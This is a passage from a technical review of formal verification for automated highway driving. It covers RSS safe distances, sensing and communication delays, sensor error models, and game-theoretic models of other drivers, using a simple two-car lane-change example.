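Under RSS, when the gap falls below d, the follower may accelerate at no more than a_accel during the response time. After that it must brake at a_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz et al. prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a follower obeying this rule never hits the car ahead. The proof covers any number of cars, because each car applies the rule to every other car separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit. The proof also assumes that the car ahead obeys its duty not to brake harder than a_max.

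The safe distance in the two-car model is so short because its cars never stop. B can slow at most from 30 to 25 m/s, and A can match this within one step, so a one-second delay shortens the gap by 5 m and there is no braking distance. With both cars at 30 m/s, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 103 m.

The model could be extended to leads of up to 22 cells and seven speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. It would then have 8,820 states, which is still few for a model checker. The main difficulty is deciding how hard the cars may brake.

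### Choosing the numbers

The distance is very sensitive to its parameters. The table changes one value at a time, with both cars still at 25 m/s:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 78 m |
| Response time 0.8 s | 70 m |
| Response time 0.3 s | 50 m |
| Follower sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 48 m |
| Follower sure to brake at only 3 m/s² | 108 m |
| Car ahead could stop on the spot | 117 m |

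Published values differ accordingly. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts other vehicles' movements, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways and estimates acceleration limits from data. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, gives 0.3 s with the same acceleration and braking values as above. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion.

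Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that engineers cannot measure the right parameter values because the follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. A high a_max makes the proof's assumption more likely to hold but leads to very defensive driving. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these define what one driver may expect of another.

Road conditions make the choice harder. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, find that allowing for worst-case variation can severely restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations no setting guarantees safety. Conditions that change during braking are especially difficult. If a follower 78 m behind reaches a wet patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it should have been 108 m behind, but it is too late to drop back.

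### The gaps drivers keep

Human drivers leave much less room. The heavy vehicles that Li, Li and Ni studied changed lanes at about 25 m/s, and half of them were less than 47 m behind the vehicle ahead. The average distance was 70 m because a minority left very long gaps. The cars had a median speed of 30 m/s and a median distance of 35 m, compared with 103 m under RSS. Three quarters of the cars were within 58 m of the vehicle ahead.

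Better brakes alone would not quite eliminate this difference. If the follower could brake at 8 m/s², as hard as the car ahead, the formula with a one-second response would still give 39 m at 30 m/s. If it also responded within 0.3 s, the formula would give 11 m.

The comparison assumes equal speeds, but the formula gives a shorter distance when the car ahead is faster. The drivers were also changing lanes, perhaps often to overtake, so they may have been closer than usual to the car ahead. Ordinary gaps do not prove that shorter distances are safe. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, from UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, began as a response to a rise in accidents caused by insufficient distance.

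German traffic law requires that an overtaking driver not endanger those following in the next lane. The legal experts consulted for *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, 2019) interpret this as leaving a safe distance for the car behind.

If all cars drive at 25 m/s and have the same parameters, A needs 78 m in front and 78 m behind, plus its own 5 m, so it would have to wait for a gap of 161 m. In traffic where half the drivers follow at 47 m or less, such gaps are rare, and other drivers are likely to move into them first. A provably safe car may therefore hardly ever change lane.

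### Seeing the other car late

The RSS formula allows for a slow response but assumes that the follower always knows both cars' current positions and speeds. Real sensors and computers deliver this information late. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the RSS rules so that each car acts on observations that may be out of date by up to the response time. They argue that cars using the original distance will then crash. That distance has no margin in the worst case, so any additional delay leaves the follower too little room.

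In the 78 m example, suppose the follower sees everything one second late. Its one-second response then starts a second after the car ahead began to brake. The obvious fix is to count both delays as response time, which raises the safe distance to 120 m. With an observation delay of 0.1 s, the distance would be 82 m.

This repair needs its own proof, as Roohi and colleagues point out for any change to the formula. It would also have to limit the follower's acceleration at all times, since RSS limits acceleration only once a situation has become dangerous, and the follower hasn't yet detected the danger.

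Roohi and colleagues posed the problem as a challenge to developers of verification tools. They compared ten tools or tool versions, including UPPAAL, and none could express delays in the cars' motion.

### Checking the distance by machine

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. At the Technical University of Munich, Rizaldi and his co-workers proved a safe distance in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Linker also used. In their model, the car ahead brakes to a standstill, and the follower holds its speed for a reaction time and then does the same. They distinguish five cases:

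1. The follower stops before the point where the car ahead began to brake. There is no collision.
2. The follower would stop level with the car ahead or beyond it. The cars collide.
3. The follower has caught up by the end of its reaction time. The cars collide.
4. The follower stops short of where the car ahead was at the end of the reaction time. There is no collision.
5. In all remaining situations, the result depends on whether the cars meet while both are still braking.

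The fifth case shows that comparing only where the cars stop can be wrong. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s, reacts after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead drives at 20 m/s and brakes at only 3 m/s². Their stopping distances are 86 m and 67 m, which suggests that a gap of 20 m is enough. But with a gap of 25 m, the cars collide while both are still moving. They need a gap of just over 28 m to avoid this. RSS avoids this case because it assumes that the car ahead may brake harder than the follower.

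Rizaldi and colleagues turned the analysis into a program and proved that it approves a distance exactly when no collision can follow in the model. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the team also verified a version that calculates with intervals. This version never approves an unsafe distance, but it may reject a safe one.

For the 25 m/s example with the same braking values, their analysis gives 64 m instead of 78 m, because their follower doesn't accelerate during its reaction time. A computer has checked all of the reasoning, but this check cannot establish how the follower behaves in that second. Rizaldi also criticises an earlier UPPAAL verification of a cruise controller for taking 5 m as the safe distance without justification, a criticism that also applies to the two-car model.

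### Messages that arrive late

Cars that announce their plans by radio face a further delay. Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel (2019), in *VERIFCAR*, studied its effects with a model in UPPAAL. Each car decides on its acceleration and direction ten times a second and broadcasts the path it intends to take. The model updates all positions every 0.1 s. It assumes perfect sensors, so only the messages about the cars' intentions can arrive late or get lost.

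In the main scenario, car B drives at 35 m/s behind a slower car A at 20 m/s, while car C joins from a slip road at 28 m/s. All three want to end up in the right lane. Arcile and his co-authors measured danger by the time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if they carried on as they were. They searched all runs for the lowest value:

| Message delay | Lowest value, A and B | Lowest value, B and C | Search time |
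|---|---|---|---|
| always 40 ms | 2.90 s | never on course to collide | 4 s |
| 30 to 40 ms | 1.03 s | 1.50 s | 11 s |
| 0 to 90 ms | 1.03 s | 1.50 s | 53 s |

The varying delay is more dangerous than the fixed one, even though it never exceeds 40 ms in the second row. This is because B decides 30 ms after A, so a message from A that takes 30 ms can arrive just in time for B's decision. If the message takes longer, B acts on A's old plan for another tenth of a second. A test that used only the longest delay would have missed the most dangerous run.

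They also switched off single radios. When B could no longer receive messages, B and A collided. Doubling the sideways safety margin from 0.5 m to 1 m prevented that collision. When B could no longer send, B and C could collide even with the 1 m margin. A margin of 1.6 m prevented all collisions, but then neither of the other cars could overtake the slow car A.

More communication did not always help. In a second scenario, a collision became possible when the cars could ask each other to delay a manoeuvre. The lowest time to collision between A and B was 0.90 s without these requests and 0 s with them. When a roadside unit coordinated the cars instead, the lowest time was 1.40 s.

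These results are more reliable as warnings than as proofs of safety, because the model rounds positions to 0.1 m at every update. A car at a constant 25.4 m/s should advance 2.54 m per update but advances 2.5 m, so after 10 s it is 4 m behind its true position. The rounding shrinks the set of possible states by a factor of 8,000, but the model is no longer an over-approximation. A full proof would have to let the car reach either of the two nearest rounded positions, or add a margin for the rounding error.

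Cars could also agree in advance on when each will act. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) extends the logic of lanes and reservations with clocks, so that a car's requirements can include times. Each car sends a roadside unit the timed sequences of events that would satisfy its requirements. The unit combines them, looks for accelerations that satisfy every car, and sends each car its part of the plan. Bischopink proves that if the unit finds a plan, all requirements hold up to the chosen time limit, and that if it finds none, no such plan exists.

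Bischopink's worked example contains a mistake. Cars A and B both drive at speed 4, with B ahead, and the gap must shrink from 21 to 15 after exactly five time units. Bischopink states that A cannot achieve this with a single change of acceleration, and gives a solution with two changes, to 0.75 at the start and to −6 after four time units. But the gap in his solution is already 15 after four time units, then dips to 14.25 and returns to 15 at five. A constant acceleration of 0.48 meets the requirement, since ½ × 0.48 × 5² = 6. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but it shows why such calculations are worth checking by machine.

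Bischopink leaves open whether the unit can compute a plan fast enough for motorway driving. The unit has to try every combination of the cars' proposals, and ten proposals from each of five cars give 100,000 combinations. A car driving at 25 m/s travels 25 m during each second of computing.

He argues that if no plan exists, the cars still do not collide, because each car's reservation is long enough for it to stop. This holds only if the reservation includes the distance travelled during the reaction time. At 25 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 39 m to stop, or 64 m if it takes a second to react.

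## Driving on imperfect sensing

All the strategies so far use exact values, even when those values arrive late. The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that a car knows which state it is in. Real cars infer their state from cameras, radar and lidar, and their estimates can be wrong by metres or miss a vehicle.

### Strategies based on observations

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives each player an observation function, which maps every state to what the player sees in it. A strategy maps sequences of observations to moves, so it must choose the same move after any two histories that look the same to the player, or the same move probabilities if it is randomised.

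In the two-car model, suppose A knows its own lane and speed and B's lane, but not B's speed. Its sensor measures the lead with an error of up to one cell. To fit this into the definition, we add the sensor reading to the state and let A observe the reading instead of the true lead. When the reading is 0, the true lead may be −1, 0 or 1, and B may be slow or fast, so A has to make one choice that suits all six situations.

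### A lane change that A can no longer guarantee

The cars start abreast and slow, with A on the left. B still respects the duty assumption not to change lanes while abreast of A. With exact sensing, the coin-tossing strategy would get A safely into the right lane with probability 1.

With the blurred sensor, B can prevent this. It stays in its lane, drives fast when A is one cell ahead, and drives slow when A is one cell behind. A's lead then stays between −1 and 1 whatever speeds A chooses, and the sensor may read 0 at every step. In that case, A never gets the reading of 2 that would prove it is clear of B.

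A's coin does not help either. Suppose B picks its first speed by tossing a coin of its own, and whenever the cars are abreast after that, it repeats A's last speed. B is then always one step behind A, and after each step

lead = A's latest speed − B's first speed,

in cells per step, because B's later moves cancel out A's earlier ones. The cars are abreast exactly when the two speeds in the formula are equal. A's readings are all 0 and tell it nothing about B's first coin toss, so the chance that the cars are abreast is 1/2 after every step. Whenever A moves over, it has at least an even chance of steering into B's side.

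Tossing the coin is itself dangerous now, because A doesn't know when to stop. For example:

1. A drives fast and B slow, so the lead becomes 1.
2. Both drive fast, and the lead stays at 1.
3. A's coin tells it to slow down, while B changes to the left lane at its fast speed. The lead falls to 0 and the cars share a cell.

B was not abreast when it began to change lane, so it has kept to the duty assumption. A can still guarantee no collision by staying in its lane and never changing speed. For instance, if A always drives fast, its lead never shrinks.

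The sensor error removes the guarantee that A can change lanes, but A can still do so when B's driving allows it. For example, if B holds a steady 25 m/s and A drives fast, the lead reaches 3 after three steps. The sensor must then read at least 2, so A can safely move over.

An error of 5 m is much too large for a good lidar measuring a car alongside. It is more typical of a camera estimating the distance to a car 100 m away, as the measurements below show. A could also avoid the trap if it could measure B's speed exactly, because it could then calculate its current lead by adding up the speed differences over time from the known starting lead.

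### Why checking becomes harder

When sensing is imperfect, a move that is safe in one state may be unsafe in another that looks the same to A. The checker therefore has to track the set of states A might be in, whereas with exact sensing it can discard unsafe states one at a time.

A starts with a known lead of 0. After it drives fast for one step and reads 0, the lead may be 0 or 1. If it then slows down and reads 0 again, the lead may be −1, 0 or 1. As long as A keeps reading 0, a lead of 0 remains possible, because B may have matched all of A's moves.

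For each of the eight combinations of A's lane, A's speed and B's lane that A can see, there are 7 × 2 = 14 possible combinations of lead and B's speed. These form 2^14 − 1 = 16,383 non-empty sets, or about 131,000 across all eight, compared with 112 states in the original model. A laptop can handle this, but the number of sets doubles with every additional hidden possibility.

The problem is worse if A and B want to cooperate and each has its own faulty sensor. A must consider what B may have seen, what B may believe A has seen, and so on, which no single set of possible states can capture. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can settle such questions in general. The proof encodes a Turing machine, a simple model of any computer, as a game between players with partial views. An algorithm that could check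 these games could therefore decide whether any program runs for ever, which is known to be impossible.

Some restricted cases remain decidable:

| What the players see | What they remember | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | The whole history | Polynomial time for ATL |
| Only their own observations | The whole history | Undecidable for ATL |
| Their own observations, in an order where each player sees at least as much as the next | The whole history | Decidable for ATL\* |
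| Only their own observations | A fixed number of memory states | Decidable for probabilistic ATL |

The third row follows from a more general theorem in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018). The theorem would cover two cooperating cars if one of them received all of the other's sensor readings. The set-tracking method for a single car is the simplest case because there is only one observer.

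The last row comes from the 2026 paper by Berthon, Katoen and colleagues. They represent memory as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and prove that this is more powerful than remembering the last few observations. For example, the repaired coin-tossing strategy in the previous section needs one bit of memory to record that A has driven fast ever since the reported lead was positive, however long ago that was.

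### Bounds, probabilities and robust strategies

Engineers can describe sensor errors in several ways, and the meaning of a guarantee depends on which they choose.

The example above uses a **worst-case bound**. The sensor may be wrong by up to one cell, and the strategy must work for every pattern of errors within that limit. The guarantee holds on every run as long as the bound holds, and it requires no assumption about how often errors occur. However, the strategy must also work when the sensor always reads 0 while A is one cell ahead, however unlikely that is. This can rule out manoeuvres that would almost always succeed.

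The alternative is to assign probabilities to the sensing errors. If only one car makes decisions, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The car assigns a probability to each state it might be in, together called its belief, and updates this belief with each sensor reading. The 2022 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues covers both these models and fully observable ones.

Suppose A's sensor is right 80% of the time, reads one cell too high 10% of the time and one cell too low 10% of the time. After A has driven fast for one step, its lead is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both cars then drive fast, so the lead does not change, and the sensor reads 1 three times. If the errors are independent, the probability of these readings is 0.8³ = 0.512 with a lead of 1 and 0.1³ = 0.001 with a lead of 0. The chance that the cars are abreast is therefore 0.001/0.513, or about 0.2%.

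A guarantee based on such a model limits how often collisions happen. A collision risk of 0.2% per lane change would mean 2,000 collisions in a million lane changes, so the acceptable figure must be far lower. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is. In *Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion*, Zhang, Sun and Haesaert (2024) design a controller that keeps the risk from other drivers' unknown intentions below a chosen level ε. It turns each probabilistic limit into a safety margin of κ standard deviations. For a risk of one in a thousand, κ is about 3.1 if the uncertain quantity follows a normal distribution, but √((1 − ε)/ε), or about 31.6, if the engineer knows only its mean and variance. For a position error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margin is 1.5 m with the normal distribution and 16 m with only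 the mean and variance. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the car knows the distribution in advance and does not update it while watching the other drivers, which they acknowledge is not always realistic.

**Robust strategies** are a compromise between these approaches. Berthon and colleagues allow every transition probability to differ from its estimated value by up to ε, and require the strategy to work for all the resulting models. In their example, two companies share a river and decide at each step whether to treat their wastewater. When the water quality is normal, one company can guarantee a 50% chance of high quality in the next step by treating its waste, even if the other does not. If the probabilities may be off by 0.05, it can guarantee only 45%. If both companies treat their waste, they can still guarantee at least 95%.

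With the same tolerance, the sensor above may read one cell too high up to 15% of the time and be right only 75% of the time. After three readings of 1, the chance that the cars are abreast may then be as high as 0.8%, four times the earlier figure.

For deterministic strategies with a fixed amount of memory, Berthon and colleagues prove that this kind of check is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class slightly above NP. The known algorithms always finish but can take exponential time. The check becomes harder if the model has many uncertain probabilities that depend on one another.

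Allowing for inaccurate probabilities does not cover errors that persist. In these models, the sensor makes a fresh error at each step unless the engineer adds a lasting fault to the state. If the sensor made the same error in all three readings, the second and third would add no information:

| Assumption about the sensor | Chance of being abreast after one reading of 1 | After three readings of 1 |
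|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, known rates | 11% | 0.2% |
| Independent errors, rates off by up to 0.05 | up to 17% | up to 0.8% |
| The same error every time | 11% | 11% |

### Vehicles that the sensors cannot see

A sensor can also miss a vehicle that is hidden or out of range, and RSS has rules for this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first consider assuming that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. A car that assumed this could never join a main road from behind a building, since a fast enough hidden car would always make the move dangerous.

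They therefore let a car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably. This means that hidden vehicles keep their speed within limits that depend on the road and on who has priority, and that they have kept a safe distance from one another. Once a vehicle comes into view, the usual rules apply. A car must also avoid creating an unreasonable situation for others who may not see it.

The speed limit matters most for lane changes, where a fast car may approach from behind. Suppose A drives at 25 m/s and uses the parameters that gave a safe distance of 78 m in the previous section. If it assumes no hidden car exceeds 130 km/h, it has to see about 180 m behind it before moving over. If it allows for a car at 200 km/h, which is legal on some stretches of German motorway, it has to see about 430 m.

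Blocked views also lead to accidents in which no party is clearly responsible under RSS. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower must also swerve if it can do so without causing another accident. If it cannot, it hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car ahead broke that rule but was not involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this case.

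The follower could avoid the problem by always leaving room for a hidden stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, with the same parameters, it would need 159 m instead of 103 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach as incompatible with normal motorway driving, based on a much lower figure of 45 m.

They prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules, even when some cannot see one another. The proof starts with pairs of road users that are close together and works outwards, assuming that any two hidden from each other have a third between them. It does not cover vehicles hidden by a bend or the crest of a hill, or those beyond the sensors' range. A planner can also lose a detected car because of how it stores the road, as "More cars and real planning software" explains.

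Schwammberger's *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (2017) extends Multi-Lane Spatial Logic, the logic of lanes and reservations, to city intersections where cars have less information about one another. Controllers for turning cars make up for the missing information by broadcasting messages to helpers, much as the helper controller does on the motorway. This works provided that the messages arrive. The motorway version still treats the positions a car perceives as exact, so it would not help A with its blurred lead.

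### Measured errors at motorway range

Most public driving data come from cities and cover only short distances. Two datasets from 2026 extend to 400 m. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026), in *TruckDrive*, recorded trucks in eight US states, mostly on highways, and tested existing perception models after training them on the new data. These results show how accuracy falls with distance:

| Measure | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
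|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance error, best stereo camera method | 2.5 m | 8.3 m | 20 m |
| Detection score, camera only | 36% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Detection score, lidar and camera | 32% | 23% | 23% |

The detection score is mean average precision, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms. It covers all object types, including road debris, so the score for cars alone may be higher. The distance errors are averaged over whole images, not over vehicles. Even so, an error of 8.3 m is larger than one cell of the two-car model, and it occurs at a distance where A needs to judge the gap behind it.

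Ghilotti and colleagues also tested systems that follow objects over time. The best of them found only 21.5% of the objects it should have tracked. These were research models designed for city driving, and their results are weak evidence of how well the systems in commercial vehicles perform. The makers of those vehicles rarely publish comparable figures.

*AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar that measures each point's speed towards or away from the sensor as well as its distance. At 200 to 400 m, a car returns only about 13 to 15 points. With positions alone, four detection models scored between 0.31 and 0.50 (out of 1) on moving vehicles. Adding speed raised the scores to between 0.63 and 0.72. Combining five scans without speed gave scores between 0.52 and 0.62, but the scans took half a second, during which a car at 60 mph travels 13 m. Four of the five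 authors work for Aeva, which makes the lidar. The benchmark also leaves out objects with fewer than five points, which are the hardest to detect.

Errors in speed remained large. At the same range, the models' estimates of how far points on moving objects had moved were off by about 50 cm, even with the extra speed data. If this is the error between consecutive scans, a tenth of a second apart, it amounts to a speed error of about 5 m/s, which is the difference between slow and fast in the two-car model.

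This lidar would not measure the speed of a car beside A, either, because it detects movement only along the line of sight, and a car alongside moves at right angles to that line. Narasimhan and colleagues list vehicles in the next lane, seen by side-facing sensors, as an example of this limitation. A's software has to estimate the speed from successive positions.

### Whether errors behave like independent noise

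Many models add a new random error to each measurement. For example, *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) simulates 5 km of highway on which connected cars share what they detect. It adds normally distributed errors with an average of zero to the position and speed of every detected object, and to the satellite-based positions of the cars that report them.

This gets several things wrong. Errors grow with distance, as the TruckDrive results show, and they take different forms. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded but lasting bias, and describes all three as common in practice.

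Lasting errors matter most for the guarantees above. *CoMET* (2026) studies roadside sensors that send passing cars the positions of nearby objects. If the roadside unit or the car has a slightly wrong estimate of its own position, every object in the message shifts by the same amount. The shift persists from message to message, so averaging over many objects or messages does not remove it. It makes the reported cars' distances from the receiving car wrong, while the distances between the reported cars stay correct.

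Such errors are also harder for the car to notice. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes simulations in which researchers shifted the reported positions of objects. A check for implausible motion caught more than 95% of brief errors above 0.4 m in one scenario. It did much worse with permanent shifts, because an object that is always 1 m out of place still moves plausibly.

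A sensor can also miss the same vehicle in many consecutive scans. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that one long gap in detection may be more dangerous than several short ones, although standard accuracy scores do not distinguish between them. Suppose a sensor that scans ten times a second misses a particular car in 1% of scans. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in any given ten consecutive scans is 1 in 10^20. If the misses always come in runs of ten, the car disappears for a full second about once every 100 seconds. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, therefore requires an explicit link between the error rate for single images and the probability of a dangerous sequence.

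Some evidence suggests that errors on highways cluster around lane changes. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that prediction errors on American highway data stay low for long periods, with occasional episodes of high risk when vehicles change lanes or merge. These errors are in predicting where vehicles will go rather than sensing where they are, but a planner depends on both.

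The usual argument for using several sensors also assumes that their failures are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object, and aim for at most one fatality per 10^9 hours of driving. If each of two subsystems fails dangerously about once in 10^5 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10^10 hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, they fail together about once in 10^7 hours, a hundred times the target rate. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this shared cause.

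## Modelling the other driver

The third premise of the transfer argument is that the other drivers behave as the model allows. Better sensors do not help here, because A can know exactly where B is and still be wrong about what B will do next. Researchers usually model the other driver in one of four ways: as an opponent who may do anything, as a partner who follows the rules, as a self-interested player, or with a statistical model of how people drive.

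The choice decides the verdict in the two-car model. Cars A and B again start abreast and slow, and A, on the left, wants to reach the right lane without a collision:

| Model of B | Verdict for A |
|---|---|
| May make any move | A cannot rule out a collision |
| May make any move except a lane change while abreast | A gets in with probability 1 by tossing a coin |
| Follows an agreed plan | A gets in after two steps |
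| Wants only to avoid a collision | A gets in safely in some equilibria and collides in others |
| Never changes lane, and drives slow in nine steps out of ten | If A drives fast, it gets in within two steps 90% of the time and within three steps 99% of the time |

### An opponent who may do anything

A guarantee against an unrestricted B requires no data about how people drive. It holds against a drunk driver, a sleeping driver or a car with faulty software, as long as B's car cannot do anything the model doesn't allow.

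The drawback is that A has no strategy that guarantees safe overtaking, however slowly B drives. In the two-car model the lead changes by at most one cell per step, so A must pass through lead 0 to get ahead of B, and there B can steer into A. A real car alongside another can sometimes escape by braking, but then it still has not overtaken.

### A partner who keeps the rules

At the other extreme, B follows its half of a joint strategy, as in the claim-and-reserve protocol of Hilscher and colleagues. The result then covers only traffic in which every car follows the strategy, and the model can leave out conflicts between the drivers' goals. In the two-step plan, B holds its speed while A pulls ahead. If B's driver is in a hurry and speeds up too, the cars stay side by side, and if A is on a slip road, it reaches the end with B still alongside.

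A weaker assumption is that B obeys the traffic rules. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, use it in a planner with two layers. The upper layer is a game on a graph. Each node is a context, such as which car is in which lane, and either the planner's car or its surroundings choose the next node. The designers write the car's task in temporal logic, and an algorithm computes a strategy template, which contains three kinds of restriction:

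- moves that the car must never make;
- moves that it may make only finitely often;
- groups of moves from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the same context.

Every strategy that follows a winning template fulfils the task, so the car can wait to see what the others do before it picks a move.

The lower layer is a contingency game. It lists what the other drivers might do next in the current context, estimates a probability for each possibility from their recent motion, and plans a separate trajectory for each. Up to a chosen branching time, all these trajectories must use the same steering and acceleration, because it is still uncertain which possibility is real. After that time, the planner treats this uncertainty as resolved.

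Schweppe and Schmuck simulated a straight motorway with three lanes and three cars. The planner's car was behind a slow car while a fast car moved from the third lane into the middle lane. The planner inferred the fast car's intention once that car had switched lanes, waited for it to pass and then overtook the slow car. A conventional planner with a short planning horizon pulled out in front of the fast car and forced it to brake. With a longer horizon, it also avoided the conflict but reacted later.

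The strategy template carries the guarantee, and it does so only for the game on the graph. In that game the players take turns, and the two-car model has already shown that the order of moves can reverse a verdict. The specification also has the form

G (the others keep their duty) → G (the car meets its requirements)

If another driver breaks a duty even once, the left side of the implication is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the planner's car does. A strategy could even satisfy the formula by forcing a breach, for example by cutting in so closely that the other driver cannot keep a safe distance. Designers can close part of this loophole by making the planner's car meet its requirements at least until another driver breaks a duty.

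The motion layer has no comparable guarantee. Its solver replaces constraints with penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. The planner also activates some constraints only when it assigns the corresponding context a high enough probability, so it may not constrain the plan at all for an unlikely move by B. In return, the solver is fast. It took 39 ms on average for a merge with three cars and a horizon of 30 steps, while two existing solvers took 0.4 s and 1 s. Schweppe and Schmuck tested the complete planner on a small mobile robot, but tested motorway driving only in simulation.

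### A driver with goals of their own

Most drivers neither attack nor cooperate unconditionally. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives each car a preferred speed and lane, and penalties for missing them, accelerating and changing lane. The cars then plan one after another, each treating the others' latest plans as fixed. For every lane and time step, the program removes the stretches of road too close to another car. Each remaining gap, combined with the allowed speeds, forms a convex set. The program builds a graph by linking each set to those the car can reach in the next step. The path with the lowest total penalty gives both the manoeuvre and the speeds. The cars keep replanning until the total penalty stops falling.

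Cars in the same lane must keep a minimum distance, and cars side by side in neighbouring lanes must not swap lanes simultaneously. The second rule excludes the one-step lane swap from the first section. The short time step of 0.3 s helps the first rule exclude side collisions. If the speeds differ by 5 m/s, the cars move only 1.5 m relative to each other in a step, so a car that steers into its neighbour's side would still be too close at the end of the step, provided the minimum distance exceeds a car length by more than 1.5 m.

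However, a complete lane change in the game takes one of these steps. The average lane change in the German motorway data took 5.7 s, about nineteen times as long, so the game leaves out anything drivers might do during the other five seconds.

Käfer and colleagues prove that if the cost of every new plan is at most ε above the lowest available, replanning leads in the limit to plans from which no car can lower its cost by more than ε by switching alone. They acknowledge that the condition on new plans is hard to verify, because the program solves a simplified problem whose answer is often exact but can be far off.

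The proof also has a gap. It needs the total cost never to rise between updates, but a nearly optimal update can raise it. Suppose ε is 0.5. Car 2 has a plan that costs 0 and another that costs 0.4 and leaves a gap for car 1. Car 1 has a plan costing 0 that needs the gap, and plans costing 0.5 and 1 that do not. The following cycle can then repeat forever:

1. The gap is open, and car 1 chooses the plan that costs 0.5.
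2. Car 2 closes the gap, which brings its own cost down to 0.
3. Car 1 switches to the plan that costs 1.
4. Car 2 opens the gap again.

Every choice is within 0.5 of the best available, but after the last step, switching would improve car 1's result by 1. Cars can avoid this cycle by keeping their old plans unless a new one is better.

The problem did not arise in the simulations. The simplified problem gave exact answers, and the total cost fell with every round in 100 random scenarios. In the main example, two of six cars merged from a lane that was ending. The program needed 297 s to plan about 9 s of driving, which is far too slow for use in a moving car.

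Even an exact equilibrium would be weak evidence of how a real B would behave. The program needs every driver's preferred speed and lane as inputs, and Käfer and colleagues note that the result can depend on the initial plans and on the order in which the cars update them.

Li, Oyler and colleagues, in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, assume that drivers reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 driver reacts to the car in front and ignores everyone else. A level-1 driver learns by trial and error in simulation how best to drive among level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver learns to drive among level-1 drivers. The model includes no higher levels because people in experiments rarely reason at level 3. Each simulated driver perceives the traffic coarsely, through 11 observations with three possible values each, such as whether the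 car ahead is close, at a normal distance or far away.

Engineers can test an automated car in a simulator where these drivers make up the traffic, with up to 30 cars. This helps find faults, but the simulator bars drivers from moving into a car alongside, so the automated car never meets a driver who breaks this duty. The drivers' levels also affect what happens in the two-car model when both cars want to exchange lanes. A level-1 driver expects the other car to hold its speed, and therefore speeds up. Against a level-0 driver this works at once, but two level-1 drivers both speed up and stay abreast.

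Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints*, model an automated car overtaking a human driver as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response for itself. The modelled human tries to hold a steady speed, avoid harsh acceleration and, once the other car is just ahead, drop back to a comfortable distance. Yu and colleagues adjusted the weights of these goals by trial and error until the predictions matched the most common responses in the highD recordings.

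People do not always give the most common response, so the planner adds a normally distributed error to the predicted acceleration, with a variance estimated from the same data. It then keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen limit. That limit holds only if the errors are normally distributed, and the previous section showed how much larger the safety margin becomes without that assumption. The model also assumes that the human stays in lane, so it does not cover a driver who pulls out while A is passing. Yu and colleagues simulated polite and aggressive human drivers and report safer, faster and more comfortable overtaking than with existing methods.

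### A cognitive model of a human driver

A model can also include human mistakes. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) starts from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that includes limits such as fading memory and slow movement. Dario Salvucci used ACT-R in 2006 to build a model driver with three modules that run in turn. One steers and controls the speed, one occasionally checks for other cars, and one decides whether to change lane.

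The scenario is a 500 m stretch of two-lane motorway with a slower car, B, ahead. Here the human drives the car under study, A, and B holds its speed. The study therefore does not model how another driver reacts to A, although researchers could use the same cognitive model for B's driver.

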